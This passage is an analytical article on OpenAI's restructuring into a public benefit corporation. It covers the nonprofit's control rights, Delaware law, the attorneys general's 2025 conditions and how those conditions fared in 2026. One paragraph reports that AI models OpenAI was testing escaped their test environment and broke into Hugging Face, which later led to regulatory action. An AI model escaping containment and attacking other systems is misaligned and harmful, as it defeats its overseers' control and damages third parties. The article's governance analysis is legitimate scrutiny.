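OpenAI says independent financial advisers advised the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. OpenAI does not say there whether Altman, a director, voted. After the restructuring, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. It would be hard to call a negotiation between two such boards arm's-length, so the outside reviews matter more than usual.

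Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, conducted the better documented of these reviews. She hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. Her aims included fair treatment for the nonprofit, "both financially and in terms of access to OpenAI's technology", according to the Delaware Department of Justice. She secured the nonprofit access to the company's research, models and staff. Like the footage rights that Takagi suggested as part of the film's price, this access can be used for the nonprofit's mission without selling anything.

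Jennings did not object to the deal, but her announcement contains no valuation and no explicit finding that the price was fair. Her decision deserves some weight because she had her own bankers and the power to go to court. But outsiders cannot check the calculation, and a regulator may decide not to sue over a price that is only slightly low.

### The health-care precedents

Chan Loui thought the closest precedents were health organisations that had converted from nonprofit to for-profit. The California foundations that the petitioners cited came from such conversions, some by health insurers. Horwitz, an expert on these conversions, has cautioned that a couple of the resulting foundations are quite large but should have received a lot more. So the size of OpenAI's nonprofit, now the country's largest charity, does not show that it got a fair price.

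Unlike the California foundations, which were also independent of the businesses that funded them, OpenAI's nonprofit is not independent, and most of its wealth is in the company it controls. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that more than 60 organisations have joined Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition concerned about whether the charitable assets will continue to serve the public. When discussing the overlapping boards, Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told the Chronicle, "That does not speak to independent decision-making."

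The campaign group Public Citizen urged both attorneys general to dissolve the nonprofit and put the value of its assets to charitable use, which would have been closer to the health-care model. Independent charities could then have spent the money without worrying about OpenAI's share price. The present nonprofit, by contrast, gets richer when the company it is supposed to restrain does well. But the charities would not have had the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, which Chan Loui thought money could not replace.

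## Does the mission stay protected under a public benefit corporation?

The power to choose a company's directors protects a charity's mission only if those directors are free and willing to put the mission first. Takagi's film charity instead relied on mission terms in the company's documents and managed the company itself. Takagi thought the charity should also have had a veto over amendments to those documents.

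The table applies these three safeguards to OpenAI, and the verdicts in it are not Takagi's.

| Stage | Mission terms in the company's documents | Charity in charge | No change without the charity's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the restructuring (LLC) | Yes, the mission came before profit | Yes, as manager | Unknown, because the operating agreement is private |
| December 2024 plan | A public benefit, balanced against profit | No | None announced |
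| May 2025 plan | The nonprofit's mission, balanced against profit by default | Partly, by choosing directors | Yes, for a sale or a change of mission |
| October 2025 outcome | The nonprofit's mission, which comes first only on safety and security | Partly, by choosing directors and overseeing safety | Yes, for six kinds of change |

### Managing a company and choosing its directors

Before the restructuring, the nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which managed the operating company. The nonprofit's board could therefore direct the business, for example by ordering it to delay a product. The operating agreement also said that the company's duties to the mission and to the OpenAI Charter, a public statement of principles, "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted this passage in a May 2025 letter to the two attorneys general.

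A shareholder in a corporation has much less direct power. Shareholders elect directors and vote on a few fundamental changes, such as mergers, while the directors run the business. The Delaware Supreme Court has called shareholders' control "often latent and indirect in form". If the nonprofit disliked a product, it would have to persuade the PBC's directors or replace them.

According to the May letter, replacing a PBC's directors might not help, because the new directors would have the same duty to balance profit and mission and might make the same choice. This seems overstated. Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law protects a director's balancing decision if it is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. This rule protects directors who favour the mission as much as those who favour profit. So a PBC's directors are usually allowed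 to put the mission first, whereas the LLC's managers were required to.

Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of a PBC's shares can sue its directors for getting the balance wrong. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2% would cost $25 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, so OpenAI's planned stock market listing would let far more investors bring a case. They would still have to overcome the lenient standard. The May letter says there was no known reported case of shareholders enforcing a PBC's public benefit, more than a decade after Delaware created PBCs.

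The nonprofit easily qualifies to sue, but most of its own directors sit on the board it would be suing. The attorneys general cannot bring this kind of claim, but they can act against the nonprofit's directors for neglecting their duties. Their influence over the company under charity law therefore depends on how much power the nonprofit has.

### A charity with a different purpose

Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have become "essentially a grantmaking foundation", as Chan Loui put it on 80,000 Hours. Grants for health care, education and science would be charitable, but the nonprofit's purpose concerns AGI. *An Open Letter* (Not For Private Gain, 2025) objected that the plan would transfer control over AGI's development to a for-profit enterprise.

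Chan Loui and Horwitz objected that the plan "turns the existing structure on its head" without the extraordinary circumstances that the law requires. The usual legal test for those circumstances is cy pres (Norman French for "as near as possible"). Under it, a court can redirect charitable assets if the original purpose has become unlawful, impossible or impracticable, but the new purpose has to stay close to the old one. For example, a fund for treating a disease that no longer exists might switch to a related disease.

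OpenAI's purpose had become more pressing as AI improved. OpenAI said it was making the change because investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", a passage ProMarket quotes. That is a reason to issue ordinary shares, but it does not explain why the nonprofit had to give up control. The explanation looked even weaker after OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 with the nonprofit formally in charge.

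The nonprofit now makes grants for life sciences, AI resilience, communities and the economic effects of AI. In a September assessment, Not For Private Gain (2026) considers these areas consistent with the mission. This is compatible with the group's objection to the December plan, because the nonprofit now oversees the company as well as making grants.

### What did "control" mean in May 2025?

In its letter of 15 May 2025 to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would keep control of a PBC that would operate "subject to the same mission as the nonprofit".

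Three days earlier, Tyler Whitmer and his co-authors had warned in the May letter that control might mean very little. They included Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, and Michael Dorff of the UCLA School of Law, who has written a book on public benefit corporations. OpenAI had not said what form the control would take, and according to press reports it had not decided whether the nonprofit could dismiss the PBC's directors. Not For Private Gain therefore assessed the plan under Delaware's default rules, under which the mission would lose its priority over profit and the attorneys general would lose much of their power to protect it.

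Delaware lets a company change many of the defaults in its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates it. The authors wanted OpenAI's certificate to say that directors and officers owed their primary duty to the mission. They also asked that the nonprofit be able to dismiss directors and executives, or that OpenAI set up some other independent means of enforcement.

In its letter of 15 May, OpenAI met part of the second request by promising that the nonprofit could remove directors at any time. It did not promise to put the mission above profit. The critics were right that the word "control" settled little, but they were objecting to terms that OpenAI could still change, and the attorneys general had five more months to negotiate.

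### The conditions of October 2025

The attorneys general obtained the first of the critics' requests, but only for decisions about safety and security. In those decisions, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. On other matters they balance the two, as directors of any PBC do. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where a company's commercial interests could easily conflict with its mission.

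The nonprofit also kept its Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require safety measures and stop the release of a model, even if the model's risk is within the thresholds for release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The committee's right to approve the company's actions comes from a contract that OpenAI has not published, so outsiders cannot tell whether "safety and security" covers, for example, a deal with the Pentagon.

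The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, through a special class of shares called Class N. It can also remove them, but shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. If the nonprofit voted a 26% stake against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. With a 15% stake, 78% would be enough, so dilution would weaken the nonprofit's control as well as its financial interest.

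The PBC's mission must be identical to the nonprofit's, but the wording alone does not protect much. Lévesque (2026) points out in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that the leading AI companies all say they aim to benefit humanity, and that Anthropic, a competitor no charity controls, has a similar purpose in its own certificate.

The PBC must also follow the OpenAI Charter, which contains an unusual promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain welcomed this requirement but noted that the promise is not in the PBC's certificate, where it would be legally binding.

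Takagi's safeguard against amendments came out best. California's terms are in a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement between OpenAI and Bonta's office. Under it, the PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to do any of the following:

- change its mission
- amend its governance guidelines
- sell or merge material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create other shares that can vote on directors
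- amend its certificate in a way that harms the nonprofit as holder of the Class N shares

The nonprofit must also give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a reduction in its Class N rights. The attorneys general may hire experts at OpenAI's expense to evaluate such a transaction.

The nonprofit lost its special position on AGI. OpenAI had said that it reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and because Microsoft's rights stopped at AGI, OpenAI could have built it and decided not to sell it. Under the new terms, Microsoft's rights extend to AGI, and the nonprofit can influence how AGI is used only through safety decisions and the choice of directors.

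California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would "ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose". "Ensure" is too strong. The terms are much better than the December plan and better than Delaware's defaults, but weaker than what the nonprofit had as manager of an LLC.

### Directors with two roles

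OpenAI defends the new structure by arguing that its mission and commercial success "advance together". This is partly right, since control of a company that cannot raise money is worth little. But the two can conflict, which is why there needs to be a rule that directors ignore shareholders' interests on safety.

Experts and advocates said in October 2025 that there were numerous ways the for-profit, rather than the nonprofit, could end up in control, LAist reported. Much of their concern is about the overlap between the two boards.

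Takagi does not treat overlapping boards as a defect, since the film charity's directors govern the joint venture to protect the film. Problems arise when the two organisations' purposes diverge. At OpenAI, a person who sits on both boards has the same duty in both roles on safety and security. On all other matters, that person must serve only the mission as a director of the nonprofit, but balance it against profit as a director of the PBC.

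Suppose OpenAI's management wants to lobby against a law that would make AI safer but cost the company billions. The PBC's directors could reasonably give weight to that cost. But the same people would also be the nonprofit's directors, and in that role they would then have to consider whether to dismiss themselves from the PBC board for doing so.

Not For Private Gain warned that if the directors are loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's power to appoint them would be "effectively meaningless" as a form of control and would mostly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. Because the two boards overlap, the attorneys general required annual training on the directors' duties to each board and at least two nonprofit directors who do not sit on the PBC's board.

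More separation between the two boards would help, but it would not remove every conflict. The critics worry that the nonprofit's warrant, which rewards a steep rise in the share price, could lead the nonprofit to favour speed over caution. That incentive would apply even if no director sat on both boards.

### How the conditions have worked in 2026

The best evidence that the new structure works comes from Kolter, who testified in the Musk trial in May 2026. He said the safety committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that its requests for information had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has not detailed when or why the committee used these powers, so it is hard to know whether the delays involved serious disagreements.

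In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. In a September assessment, Not For Private Gain asked whether the nonprofit had properly overseen the decisions that led to this. It graded OpenAI on 20 terms of the agreements with the attorneys general and found it compliant with five, presumably compliant with eight and potentially noncompliant with three. Those three concern basing safety decisions only on the mission, supporting the nonprofit and keeping the PBC's board independent. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

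The case for a breach of the mission-only rule is mostly circumstantial. The rule governs what directors may consider, and a serious safety failure does not show that any director put profit first. The assessment does not establish whether the committee had been told about earlier problems with the test environments. The incident happened during testing, so the committee's power to stop a release would not have prevented it. Its power to require safety measures during development might have, but only if the committee knew enough to use it.

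This makes the lack of staff more worrying. The authors found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. It also had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". His description sounds a lot like the December 2024 plan, which OpenAI had supposedly abandoned.

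On 9 September the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, as its second director with no seat on the PBC's board. This met the attorneys general's deadline with about six weeks to spare. *OpenAI Report Card*, published by critics in October 2026, called this the bare minimum because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sat on both boards. Two of those nine had joined in July and run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

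The same critics complained that OpenAI had dropped explicit references to safety from its mission during the restructuring. Not For Private Gain gave OpenAI a passing grade for keeping its mission unchanged, but the grade covered only changes since the restructuring. Dropping the references may have little legal effect because the Charter still covers long-term safety, though the LLC's operating agreement had specifically said "safe artificial general intelligence".

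Both attorneys general have since acted. Delaware served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). California sued both the nonprofit and the PBC on 16 November, accusing them of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance. It wants a court to order changes, impose civil penalties and make OpenAI surrender any profits from the alleged violations (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*).

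These claims rely on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to companies whether or not a charity controls them. The suit therefore shows that a state can sue a PBC over safety without going through the nonprofit. The critics' focus on charity law had made this easy to overlook. The suit does not show that Bonta thinks OpenAI has broken the 2025 memorandum.

The allegations could still matter for the mission. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If the state proves that this culture existed and caused the harm, and shows that the directors knew, those findings would be much stronger evidence of a breach than the incident itself.

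OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other labs have had similar incidents, but OpenAI's nonprofit has a duty to the mission that most of its competitors' owners do not have. The public cannot judge from other labs' failures whether the nonprofit's directors carried out that duty.
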